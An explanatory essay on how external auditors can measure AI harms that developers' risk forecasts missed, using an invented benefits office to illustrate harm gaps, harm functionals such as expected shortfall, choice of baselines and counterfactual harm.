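# How External Auditors Can Measure the Harms That an AI System's Models Missed

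## What makes a harm unmodelled

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to screen benefit claims, rank job applicants, steer cars and answer questions about health. Before such a system goes into use, its developer usually forecasts what could go wrong by listing risks, sometimes with an estimate of how often each will occur and how much damage it will do. Unmodelled harm is harm that occurs but that the forecast missed, because it left out the kind of harm, the group affected or the route by which the harm came about.

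An external auditor is a body independent of both the developer and the operator (the organisation that runs the system). It examines evidence and reports a conclusion to others. It can look for unmodelled harm, measure it and assess how much of it the system caused. It needs three quantities to start. Modelled harm is the harm that the developer or operator forecast, in kind and amount, before or during deployment. Realised harm is the harm that people or property suffered while the system was in use. The harm gap is realised harm minus modelled harm.

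### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office handles 100,000 applications a year. An AI system scores how likely each applicant is to be ineligible, and a high score leads to a refusal or a slow manual check. The developer forecast 1,000 wrongful refusals a year at a cost of 500 euros each, or 500,000 euros in all.

In practice, the office wrongly refuses 1,400 households, which lose 700,000 euros in total. Another 300 households wait so long for a decision that their landlords evict them, a harm the forecast does not include. Each eviction costs 4,000 euros, for a total of 1.2 million euros. No household is in both groups.

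| | Forecast (euros) | Realised (euros) | Gap (euros) | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 500,000 | 700,000 | 200,000 | Misestimated |
| Evictions after delays | none | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | Unmodelled |
| Total | 500,000 | 1,900,000 | 1,400,000 | |

The same split works for any system. Let *c* stand for one combination of kind, group and route, with forecast harm *m(c)* and realised harm *r(c)*, and let *F* be the set of combinations in the forecast. Then:

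Harm gap = Σ [*r(c)* − *m(c)*] over all *c* in *F*, plus Σ *r(c)* over all *c* outside *F*.

The first sum is misestimated harm and the second is unmodelled harm. Misestimated harm can be negative, so the total alone can mislead. If the developer had forecast 1.9 million euros of wrongful refusals, the overestimate of 1.2 million would have cancelled the harm from the evictions, and the gap would have been zero even though the 300 households still lost their homes. An auditor therefore has to report the two parts separately.

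The euro figures depend partly on judgement. Adding up losses across households is one choice of harm functional (a rule that assigns one number to a whole distribution of outcomes). Attributing all 300 evictions to the system assumes a baseline, such as the earlier manual process, under which none would have happened.

### Three things called "the model"

To an engineer, the model is the component that predicts or optimises a quantity. At the benefits office, that quantity is ineligibility, a measurable proxy for what matters, which is whether people receive what they are owed in time to pay the rent. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), one of the basic difficulties of AI safety is writing a formal specification of a task without leaving a substantial gap between what the designers specified and what they intended. A component that predicted ineligibility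 perfectly could still leave eligible families waiting, because the quantity it predicts does not include waiting time.

Risk managers use the word "model" for the developer's list and forecast of what could go wrong. These often lack detail. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 model cards, the standard documentation sheets for AI models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 of them (14%) had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged. That leaves 9,668 cards, or roughly 2% of the total, with substantive information about risks. Many cards on the site describe adapted copies of other models, whose makers may rely on the original's documentation, so the figure is a poor guide to what large companies document.

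The third sense belongs to guaranteed safe AI, a research proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Their definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and to overstate them where feasible.

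That requirement is narrower than it sounds. Suppose the benefits office specified that no more than 2% of applications may end in a wrongful refusal, and a verifier proved it. Delays are irrelevant to this specification, so the world model need not include them. If 1.4% of applications were wrongly refused, the guarantee would hold even after late payments had led to 300 evictions. If the specification covered evictions, the difficulty would lie in the world model, because its builders would have to know that late payments lead to rent arrears.

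Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proven safe over *n* steps will stay within the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that comes to about 37%. This rule depends on someone supplying ε, and a team that has never thought of evictions has no obvious way to allow for them. Their other reply seems stronger. Any approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, they argue, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An auditor can check an explicit world model for evictions in an afternoon, but can't do the same for assumptions that are implicit in training data.

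A harm is unmodelled if the developer's forecast leaves it out. If the risk register lists evictions with an amount, they are modelled, even if the scoring component has no variable for them. The forecast includes the formal world model, if there is one.

### Kind, group and route

The evictions are the simplest case of omission because the developer never listed that kind of outcome. Rao and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the industry by comparing the risks listed in model cards with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of real-world harms drawn from media reports. Malicious use, such as fraud with fake videos, made up 4% of the developers' risk mentions but over 22% of the recorded harms, while bias and toxic content made up 44% of mentions and 27% of harms. These percentages don't measure severity, so a category with a fifth of the incidents could account for far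 more or far less than a fifth of the damage. Some developers did list malicious use, so the comparison is evidence of neglect more than of outright omission.

A harm is also unmodelled when the forecast names the outcome but leaves out some of the people it affects. If the benefits developer had estimated wrongful refusals only for people who apply online, wrongful refusals among people who apply on paper would be unmodelled. Likewise, if a developer forecasts a system's harms for one city and then sells the system to another, the harms in the second city are unmodelled. *AI Harmonics* (2025) offers a reason why such omissions recur: risk assessment frameworks are mostly written from the point of view of the companies that provide and adopt AI, and largely overlook the people it affects.

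The causal route to a harm is the easiest thing to miss, because the outcome looks familiar. Dalrymple and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. The developer infers a failure rate of less than one in a million miles. But human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and then the inference no longer holds. The developer had considered collisions, but not collisions caused in this way. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, gives a similar example with chatbots, where developers build filters against disallowed outputs while users hold very long conversations that weaken the effect of safety training. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) raises the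 same concern about systems that adapt to each user, since tests on simulated users with no shared history cannot reproduce how the system behaves after months with one person.

One loss can fit several of these forms, but an auditor should count it only once. The evictions, for example, are a new kind of outcome and also have a new cause, delay instead of refusal.

Whether a harm counts as unmodelled depends on how specific the forecast is. Rao and colleagues quote entries such as "makes mistakes" and "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". If phrases this vague counted as forecasts, a developer could cover every harm with one sentence. They argue that a usable risk description must at minimum specify the situation and context in which the harm might occur, and an auditor can require the same before counting an entry as a forecast. An entry that names evictions among delayed applicants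 but gives no amount is harder to classify. The developer foresaw the harm but didn't estimate its size, so the sensible course is to record a forecast of zero and count the whole loss as misestimated rather than unmodelled.

Whether a harm is unmodelled also depends on when the developer added it to the forecast. If a developer adds evictions after the first fifty have happened, those fifty remain unmodelled and only later ones count as modelled. Such revisions depend on someone monitoring for unexpected harms, and auditors can't assume that anyone does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider at 0% on monitoring for novel risks because it found no mechanism for identifying them after deployment or acting on them.

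### Harm in the supply chain

Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* that AI assurance (their umbrella term for audits, impact assessments and certification) concentrates on harm to individuals at or after the point of use and generally overlooks harm upstream. One example is the mining of cobalt for electronic hardware. Over 70% of the world's cobalt is mined in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where, by one estimate they cite, more than 40,000 of the workers are children. Their other examples include data labelling that companies outsource to low-income countries (notably Kenya), the energy used to train models, and the use of copyrighted books and biometric data without consent.

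A typical developer's forecast omits the kind of harm in these cases, the group that suffers it and the route by which it arrives, so the harm is unmodelled. But it counts as realised only if it was suffered while the system was in use. The electricity and water that a running system consumes therefore count, as does labelling work that keeps a deployed system up to date. A mining injury years before launch and the emissions from the original training run do not. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses a broader definition that includes harm from development itself, such as copyright infringement through training on proprietary material.

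Thomas and colleagues also answer the objection that such harms also come from laptops and search engines and so belong in a separate discussion. They say that shared harms are a reason to build on existing supply-chain assurance, and that AI has made several of them worse. This is a persuasive case for examining the harms, but it helps less with measuring them, because an auditor would still have to decide what fraction of a mine's injuries to attribute to one benefits office. The practical answer is to report upstream harm separately, with its own stated boundary, rather than add it to the 1.4 million euros.

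*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary in its proposal for third-party audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Its list of risks to audit includes emotional dependence on chatbots, which an auditor can connect to specific systems. The list leaves out "structural risks", the diffuse effects of AI on institutions and incentives.

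### Misestimated, unmeasured, undisclosed, unforeseeable

Misestimated harm is one of several ideas easily confused with unmodelled harm. The 400 extra refusals at the benefits office were misestimated, because the developer forecast refusals but got the number wrong, and better data would have fixed that. The evictions were unmodelled because the forecast didn't include them, and more data on refusals would not have added them.

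Harm is unmeasured when nobody recorded it, whether or not anybody predicted it. The office might have forecast wrongful refusals but never checked which of the refused applicants were eligible. The forecast omitted evictions, but court files may record them, and anyone could count them there. Some harm is also hard to count. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, financial loss and the number of people affected are easier to quantify than reputational and psychological harm. An auditor who enters hard-to-count harm as zero will understate the gap.

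A harm can be modelled without being disclosed. If the developer predicted the evictions, with a figure, in an internal memo but published nothing, they would be modelled harm, and an auditor with only public documents would misclassify them as unmodelled. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information, partly because what companies publish can mislead and partly because companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, such as details of how someone might misuse a model to build weapons.

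Courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable, which *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a draft law article by Rane, reduces to "Did they know? Should they have known?" A harm's absence from the forecast bears on whether they knew, but does not settle whether they should have known. For example, a forecast might omit that late benefits lead to unpaid rent, but a judge could well find that any benefits office should have known this. Rane describes recent litigation over Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in which the company argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in, but the jury was unconvinced. The paradox of the title is that the people best placed to foresee harmful AI behaviour, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to try. If courts treated unmodelled harms as unforeseeable, they would weaken that incentive further, because the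 developer with the shortest list of risks would have the best defence.

### Hazards, incidents and kinds of scrutiny

Perset and Aranda distinguish actual harm from potential harm. They define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident, and they count near misses as hazards. For an auditor looking for unlisted harm, it is more convenient to group near misses with incidents, since both can reveal a route to harm that the forecast lacks. In this wider sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system contributed, or nearly contributed, to harm. Perset and Aranda also note that small incidents can accumulate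 into a serious one, so an auditor can treat 300 evictions scattered over a year as a series of events rather than as separate cases.

Reducing hazards does not necessarily reduce harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrates this with Hurricane Katrina, in which nearly 1,400 people died. Attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also helped turn the flood into a disaster. The essay argues that AI developers work the same way when each one reduces the hazards of its own component. At the benefits office, the vendor could test the scoring component and the managers could test the manual checks, and both could pass, even though the two together, combined with landlords who will not wait, cause the evictions.

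Brundage and colleagues distinguish most of the terms for scrutiny that overlap in ordinary speech. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that operate them. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the applicable standards. Continuous monitoring watches for changes that could invalidate an earlier audit's conclusions. An investigation, which their glossary does not cover, starts from a past event and works back to its causes.

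At the benefits office, an evaluation would measure how accurately the component scores applications. Monitoring would detect a jump in waiting times, and an investigation would begin with one evicted family. An audit of the developer's claims would compare the 1,000 forecast refusals with the 1,400 real ones, report a shortfall of 200,000 euros, and quite possibly stop there, because it can only check claims the developer made.

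*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with the aim of accountability. The first stage it describes is harms discovery, in which auditors work out what to audit for, for instance from the reports of people whom the system has affected, though not every audit goes through every stage. The paper reserves the term "external auditor" for bodies with no contract with the company under audit, which often struggle to get information. For measuring harm, independence from the developer and operator matters more than the absence of a contract, so the term can include a firm that a regulator appoints as well as a newspaper or a university group. Audit regimes differ greatly in what they require such bodies to examine and what they allow them to see.

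Even a well-placed auditor faces what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem: confirming that a company has surfaced all its relevant systems, training runs and governance processes. The problem is worse for harms, because a company's training runs are finite and the company has records of them, while no one has a complete list of the ways a late payment can damage a household.

### Who needs the number

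A regulator who saw only the forecast would treat the benefits system as a 500,000-euro problem and set priorities accordingly. Courts need to apportion responsibility, and Brundage and colleagues point out that audit evidence can clear a company that behaved responsibly as well as expose one that did not. Insurers price a risk from loss histories and the ways losses can arise. Brundage and colleagues add that without verified data, insurers cannot tell careful customers from reckless ones, so adverse selection sets in and insurers cannot offer meaningful coverage or pricing. An insurer who had covered all the office's liabilities based on the developer's forecast would have planned for 500,000 euros in claims and faced up to 1.9 million. The evicted households have the most direct interest, because a compensation scheme based on the forecast would pay for wrongful refusals but not for evictions.

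## Harm functionals: turning outcomes into a number

The total of 1.9 million euros at the benefits office is the sum of what each household lost. An auditor could use the same facts to report, just as truthfully, that the office harmed 1,700 households, or that the 300 worst-hit lost 4,000 euros each. Each figure comes from a different harm functional, a rule that turns a list of what happened to everyone into one number.

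Let *L* be the loss that followed from an application picked at random from the year's 100,000. *L* is zero with probability 98.3%, 500 euros with probability 1.4% and 4,000 euros with probability 0.3%. These values and probabilities make up the distribution of *L*. A harm functional *ρ* maps each loss distribution to a real number, *ρ*(*L*). The most familiar example is the mean, which here is 0.014 × 500 + 0.003 × 4,000 = 19 euros.

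"Harm functional" is not a settled term in AI auditing. The closest established term is "risk functional", from finance and machine learning. *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines a risk functional as a mapping from real-valued random variables to real numbers. The paper uses law-invariant functionals, which give two systems the same number whenever their losses have the same distribution. An auditor therefore needs only the amounts and frequencies of the losses, but the number does not reflect who bore them. It would be the same whether the 300 evictions were spread across districts or all fell in one.

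### Counting, adding and averaging

Counting the harmed households requires only a yes or no for each one, so it works even when nobody knows how much each household lost. But it gives an eviction the same weight as a wrongful refusal. Evicted households were 18% of those harmed and bore 63% of the loss.

A total takes the size of each loss into account. Dividing it by the number of applications gives an average of 19 euros, which an auditor can compare with the averages at offices of other sizes or with the developer's forecast, which works out at 5 euros per application. But no household lost 19 euros, and almost all lost nothing. Adding losses also assumes that losses of the same size count equally no matter who bears them, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *Quantifying Harm*.

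Applied to future outcomes, the same calculation gives the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss times its probability. Beckers and colleagues discuss an alternative called probability weighting, which replaces each probability *p* with a weight *w*(*p*) before summing. They use it to explain why people behave as if a one-in-a-million risk of dying on a car journey were zero. It can also describe exaggerated fears, as when many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and deaths rose on balance. These weights describe how people react to risk, which makes them a poor basis for an audit. A carmaker that gave a one-in-a-million risk of death per journey a weight of zero would forecast no deaths over ten million journeys, when the expected number is ten. Part of the harm gap would then come from the weighting, so an auditor should apply the same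 functional to the forecast and to the realised harm.

### The worst-off tail

Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is the mean loss in the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes how to calculate it by sorting the outcomes, taking the chosen share from the bad end, and averaging it. At the benefits office, the worst 0.3% are the 300 evicted households, with a mean loss of 4,000 euros. The worst 1% also includes 700 of the wrongly refused households, which lowers the mean to 1,550 euros. The worst 5% includes 3,300 households that lost nothing, so the mean falls to 380 euros.

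The exact definition matters when many people suffer the same loss. Acerbi and Tasche's version always averages exactly the chosen share, so for the worst 1% it gives 1,550 euros. Another version averages everyone whose loss is at or above the threshold. For the worst 1% that threshold is 500 euros, and all 1,700 harmed households lost at least that much, so this version averages all of them and gives 1,118 euros.

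Banks long relied on a simpler figure, value at risk, which is the smallest loss within the worst slice. For the worst 1% at the office it is 500 euros, and it would still be 500 if each eviction cost 40,000. Value at risk can also hide harm when auditors look at one kind at a time. Suppose the slice is the worst 1.5%, or 1,500 households. Wrongful refusals affected 1,400 households and evictions affected 300. Each number is below 1,500, so the slice for either harm alone includes households with no loss, and value at risk is zero. Together the two harms affected 1,700 households, and value at risk is 500 euros. Two audit teams that each examined one kind of harm could therefore both report zero. Conditional value at risk avoids this problem because the figure for the whole never exceeds the sum of the figures for its parts.

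Tail figures need better data than averages do. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies how to evaluate one decision rule from records made under another. Its method first estimates the whole distribution, then calculates any number of functionals from it. If the estimated cumulative distribution is nowhere off by more than *ε*, and the largest possible loss is *D*, the error in the mean is at most *Dε*, but the error in the mean of the worst 1% can reach 100*Dε*. With *D* at 4,000 euros and *ε* at a tenth of a percentage point, these limits are 4 euros and 400 euros. They are worst-case bounds, but ordinary sampling can also distort tail figures. A random sample of 1,000 applications has about a 5% chance of containing no evictions, in which case the estimate for the worst 1% could not exceed 500 euros.

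In finance, the distribution usually describes possible outcomes for one portfolio, but at the benefits office it describes actual outcomes for 100,000 applicants in one year, so it can't show how bad another year might be. For example, a strike among the staff who do the manual checks could delay thousands of payments at once. For such cases, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends reporting stressed loss, which is the loss under a stated scenario that is severe but plausible. Auditors who report it need to list the scenario's assumptions but don't need to estimate its probability.

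### Groups and weights

The worst 1% are the people who lost most, but a regulator may care more about a group with something else in common, such as disabled applicants. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a policy that does one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Most of us would feel differently about it if all 1,000 came from one poor minority than if they were picked at random. Beckers and colleagues propose summing the harm and adding a penalty *α* if the average harm in any group exceeds the overall average by *β*, where the groups are ones the analyst must list beforehand.

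If all 300 evictions fell in a district with 5,000 applicants, they would cost that district 240 euros per applicant, compared with 12 euros across the office. With *β* set at 100 euros, that loss would trigger the penalty. But the penalty is the same whether the group is one euro over the limit or a thousand, so it is better suited to choosing between policies than to measuring harm. To measure harm, an auditor can report the loss of the worst-off group, which is the highest average loss among the listed groups.

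Records often don't show who belongs to which group. Liu and colleagues point out that conditional value at risk then gives the worst average loss over all subsets of a given size. At the benefits office, an auditor could say without any demographic data that no group of 1,000 or more applicants lost more than 1,550 euros on average, however the group is defined.

A tail average gives no weight to anyone outside the tail. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) describes a broader family, spectral risk measures, which rank outcomes from worst to best and take a weighted average. The weights must add up to one, none may be negative, and a worse outcome may never get less weight than a better one. For example, an auditor could give half the weight to the overall average and half to the average of the worst 1%, which comes to 784.50 euros at the benefits office.

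### Reversing a ranking

Suppose a vendor offers the office a second system that decides every case immediately. It causes no evictions but wrongly refuses 4,400 households, which lose 500 euros each.

| Functional | Current system | Second system | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households harmed | 1,700 | 4,400 | Current |
| Total loss (euros) | 1,900,000 | 2,200,000 | Current |
| Average per application (euros) | 19 | 22 | Current |
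| Value at risk, worst 1% (euros) | 500 | 500 | Equal |
| Mean of the worst 1% (euros) | 1,550 | 500 | Second |
| Mean of the worst 0.3% (euros) | 4,000 | 500 | Second |
| Half average, half worst 1% (euros) | 784.50 | 261 | Second |

The width of the tail also affects the comparison. The second system has the lower mean loss if the tail is narrower than 3.8% of applicants, and the current system does if it is wider. A vendor who could choose the functional after seeing the results could make either system look safer.

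### Failure, harm and severity

So far the calculations have started from losses that somebody has already counted. Before deployment nobody has them, and risk analysts usually build up an expected loss from its causes. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write it as a product:

E[Loss] = P(*F*) × P(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*]

*F* is a failure of the system, *H* is harm, *S* is the severity of the harm and *A* is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The middle term is the probability that a failure causes harm, which depends on how easily people can catch the failure. If harm is certain once the system acts on a faulty output, this term equals the probability that the system acts on it. Engineers can influence that probability through the speed of an off switch or the power of staff to override a decision.

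Suppose the component at the benefits office wrongly recommends refusing 2,800 eligible households, and staff overturn half of those recommendations before they take effect. The expected loss is 0.028 × 0.5 × 500, or 7 euros per application, which matches the 700,000 euros of wrongful refusals. Under this formula, halving the component's errors would save as much as halving the share that staff miss.

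Srivastava and Sah's own illustration is less convincing. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah rate the firm's automation at 0.9, put its maximum exposure at $500 million and infer a failure probability of about 0.98. They then estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. But in inferring the failure probability, they treat a single loss as an average and an automation rating as a probability. Their estimate for stronger oversight depends on an assumed 15% chance of harm after a failure.

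The bigger problem for an auditor is the proof's assumption that harm occurs only after a failure. At the benefits office, the designers meant uncertain cases to go to a manual check. The component correctly treated the 300 households as uncertain, and staff checked their claims correctly and eventually approved them. Nothing failed, so the formula assigns these households a loss of zero. Their evictions account for 12 of the 19 euros of harm per application, so the formula misses 63% of the total.

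In a solo paper, Srivastava amends the formula so that every term depends on the whole configured system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards, and adds two pathways to harm. Harm from intended behaviour is P(*N*) × E[*S* | *N*], where *N* is the event that a system causes harm while meeting every claim made about it. Harm from misuse is the probability of an attempt, times the probability that it succeeds, times the resulting severity. The evictions belong to the intended-behaviour pathway and contribute 0.003 × 4,000 = 12 euros, which brings the total back to 19 euros. If some households might have been in both groups, the auditor could only have put the total between 12 euros (the larger pathway) and 19 euros (the sum).

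Which pathway a harm belongs to depends on what the developer claimed. If the developer had promised a decision within 30 days, the delays would have been failures. The total harm is the same either way, but a developer who promises less will have fewer failures to report, so an auditor should always add the pathways together. The amended formula also has a place for the evictions but does not supply a figure. In a worked example about an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds, Srivastava explicitly abstains from estimating the harm from the refund policy itself because no outcome data exist. The framework has not been independently tested, as its author acknowledges.

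### Scales of severity

Averages and totals of *S* make sense only if severity has a ratio scale, one with a true zero on which "eight times as bad" means something. Euros and hours without electricity have this property, but labels such as "low" and "high" do not, even when replaced with numbers. If a wrongful refusal scores 1 and an eviction scores 3, the current system totals 2,300 points and the second totals 4,400. If an eviction scores 15 instead, the current system totals 5,900 and looks worse, even though both scorings rank the harms in the same order. Srivastava therefore excludes such labels from the formula and suggests estimating the probability that harm reaches a stated level or worse.

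Money is the most convenient common unit. An analyst can price a non-financial harm from court awards or from what people pay to avoid a risk. Poorer people can't pay as much, so the second method undervalues harm to the people a benefits office serves. An auditor should also state what each price covers. A price of four thousand euros might cover a removal van and a new deposit but leave out a child's change of school.

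Economists measure harm to health in health-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health as a fraction, so someone who lives for ten years at 0.8 loses two health-adjusted life years. This puts illness and early death on one scale. The fractions come largely from surveys in which people compare states of health. The scale has no obvious way to count a wrongful arrest or a leaked diary.

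Some harms may not belong on a common scale. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who compares one premature death with five million moderate headaches. Most people think the death is worse, however many headaches there are. Yet if harms add up and each headache has some weight, enough headaches must outweigh a death. An auditor can avoid settling this by reporting deaths and headaches separately. Srivastava does something similar, recording consequences in twelve categories and refusing to convert non-monetary harms into money to add them to financial ones.

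Reporting several numbers takes little more work than reporting one, since they can all be calculated from the same estimated distribution. But they may not produce a ranking. Auditors can rank two systems without a single score if one is worse on every measure. If each system is worse on some measures, as with the two benefits systems, whoever is accountable for the decision should decide which measures matter more.

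### The judgement inside the number

Critics correctly object that a single score hides a value judgement. Acerbi shows that any set of weights meeting his conditions gives a coherent measure, and concludes that financial arguments alone favour none of them. For an investor, the weights express a subjective attitude to risk, but for an auditor they express an attitude to other people's losses, which needs more justification. The plain total is open to the same objection, because giving every euro the same weight is also a choice.

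An auditor can't remove the judgement, but publishing the functional before seeing the outcomes stops anyone from adjusting it to fit the result, much as Srivastava requires evaluators to set acceptance thresholds before they run a test. The auditor then reports how much the conclusion depends on the choice of functional. In the comparison of the two benefits systems, the current one has the lower total as long as an eviction costs less than 5,000 euros. The estimate is 4,000 euros, so raising it by more than a quarter would reverse the ranking. With this information, readers who disagree with the valuation can still use the audit.

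Unmodelled harm makes this harder, because an auditor can't set a price in advance for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. But the auditor can decide in advance which court tariff or survey will supply the price of a new harm, and who will choose if none applies. Without such a rule, the auditor would be pricing the evictions after learning that they decide the outcome.

### Which harms have measures

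All of this assumes that someone can measure the losses. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles. It collected 791 measures from 257 papers, mostly from 2017 to 2023. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures and transparency for 21%.

They also sorted the measures by type of harm. Interpersonal harms, such as loss of privacy or autonomy, accounted for 29% and large-scale social harms for 26%. Lost resources and opportunities made up 25%, demeaning portrayals of social groups 13%, and worse service for some groups 7%. The review found no measures of technology-facilitated violence, or of cultural, socio-economic or political harm to society. Every measure of large-scale harm concerned either information or the environment.

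A measure may not capture the harm it is meant to represent. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measure of one component to harm that users later experienced. For instance, one measure in the collection gives the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content, but not how those completions affect the people who read them. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold.

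The review covers only the computing literature and stops before much of the recent work on chatbots, so it can't show that nobody measures these harms. Housing researchers, for example, count evictions. But an auditor who relied on the computing literature would have trouble detecting the evictions in the benefits office case. A typical measure for lost resources is disparate impact, the ratio of a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions to an advantaged group's. The office eventually approved the claims of all 300 evicted households, so this measure would count each one as a favourable decision.

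## Harm compared with what: baselines and causal attribution

The AI system at the benefits office may not have caused all 300 evictions. Landlords also evicted applicants when staff handled every claim by hand, and some of the 300 households might have waited too long under that process too. To measure how much harm the system caused, an auditor has to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened, and there are several ways to define "otherwise".

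### Choosing a baseline

Suppose that manual handling of the same 100,000 applications would have led to 1,200 wrongful refusals and 100 evictions, at the same cost per household.

| | Manual (euros) | System (euros) | Change (euros) | Forecast change (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 600,000 | 700,000 | +100,000 | −100,000 |
| Evictions | 400,000 | 1,200,000 | +800,000 | none |
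| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,900,000 | +900,000 | −100,000 |

The developer counted only refusals and forecast 100,000 euros less harm than under manual handling. Harm was instead 900,000 euros higher. The causal harm gap is the realised change in harm from the baseline minus the forecast change, which here is 900,000 − (−100,000), or 1 million euros. Of this, 200,000 is misestimated harm from refusals and 800,000 is unmodelled harm from evictions. The plain harm gap was 1.4 million euros because it also includes 400,000 for 100 evictions that the forecast missed but that manual handling would have caused too.

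When a system replaces an earlier process, that process is the obvious baseline. A baseline of no system works better for an optional product, such as a chatbot that people could choose not to use. If a benefits office switched off its system and put nothing in its place, it would pay nobody, and almost any system would look good compared with that.

The best available alternative can be a higher standard than the office's own past. Manual handling has the lowest total loss of the alternatives described so far, so this baseline also gives 900,000 euros of harm. But operators have some freedom in what they call an alternative. The vendor's second system, which decides every case immediately, would cause 2.2 million euros of harm. An operator who used it as the baseline could report that the current system had prevented 300,000 euros of harm.

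An auditor can also compare outcomes with what the law entitles people to. If eligible households have a right to full payment by a deadline, and the office missed that deadline for all 300 evicted households, the harm is the full 1.9 million euros. If the law sets no deadline, the evictions breach no entitlement, and only the 700,000 euros from refusals counts as harm. This baseline suits a compensation claim, because years of poor manual handling don't lower the legal standard. It is poorly suited to deciding whether the office should return to manual handling, which would still cause a million euros of harm.

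### Counterfactual harm

The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. For an action *a* in circumstances *x* with outcome *y*, compared with a default action *ā*, the harm is:

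*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*(*ā*) = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

The sum covers every outcome *y*′ that the default action could have produced. *P* is the probability of that outcome, given everything that actually happened, and *U* measures how well off the person is. Taking the maximum with zero leaves out cases in which the default would have been worse for the person, and a matching formula counts those as benefit. If an auditor estimates a 70% chance that staff would have paid a wrongly refused household, the harm to that household is 0.7 × 500, or 350 euros.

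Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both give a survival rate of 80%, so outcome statistics don't distinguish them. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all those treated, would have survived without it. Treatment 2 has the same survival rate because it saves more of the patients who would have died untreated.

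Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, the change in expected utility equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The rise of 900,000 euros at the benefits office is therefore the extra loss to some households minus whatever the system saved others.

The demonstration on trial data used a dose-response model for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, derived from a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The score for each dose was the expected improvement in symptoms minus *λ* times the expected harm, compared with no drug. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with *λ* at zero and 17.3 mg with *λ* at 100. Near the best dose, small improvements in symptoms came with large increases in harm. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment effect by only 2%.

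The result comes from a model, not from patients followed at both doses. The calculation also counts only worse symptoms than with no drug as harm, because its utility function omits side effects.

### Causes and default utilities

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use causation to define harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a companion to their *Quantifying Harm*. An event harms a person if two conditions hold. The outcome must leave the person below a default utility, which in their examples is often what the person could reasonably expect. The event, rather than some alternative, must also have caused that outcome rather than a better one.

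Lawyers and philosophers often test causation by asking whether the outcome would have happened without the event. Beckers and colleagues use a broader test from Halpern's earlier work, in which the analyst may keep some other facts as they actually were while imagining that the event had not happened.

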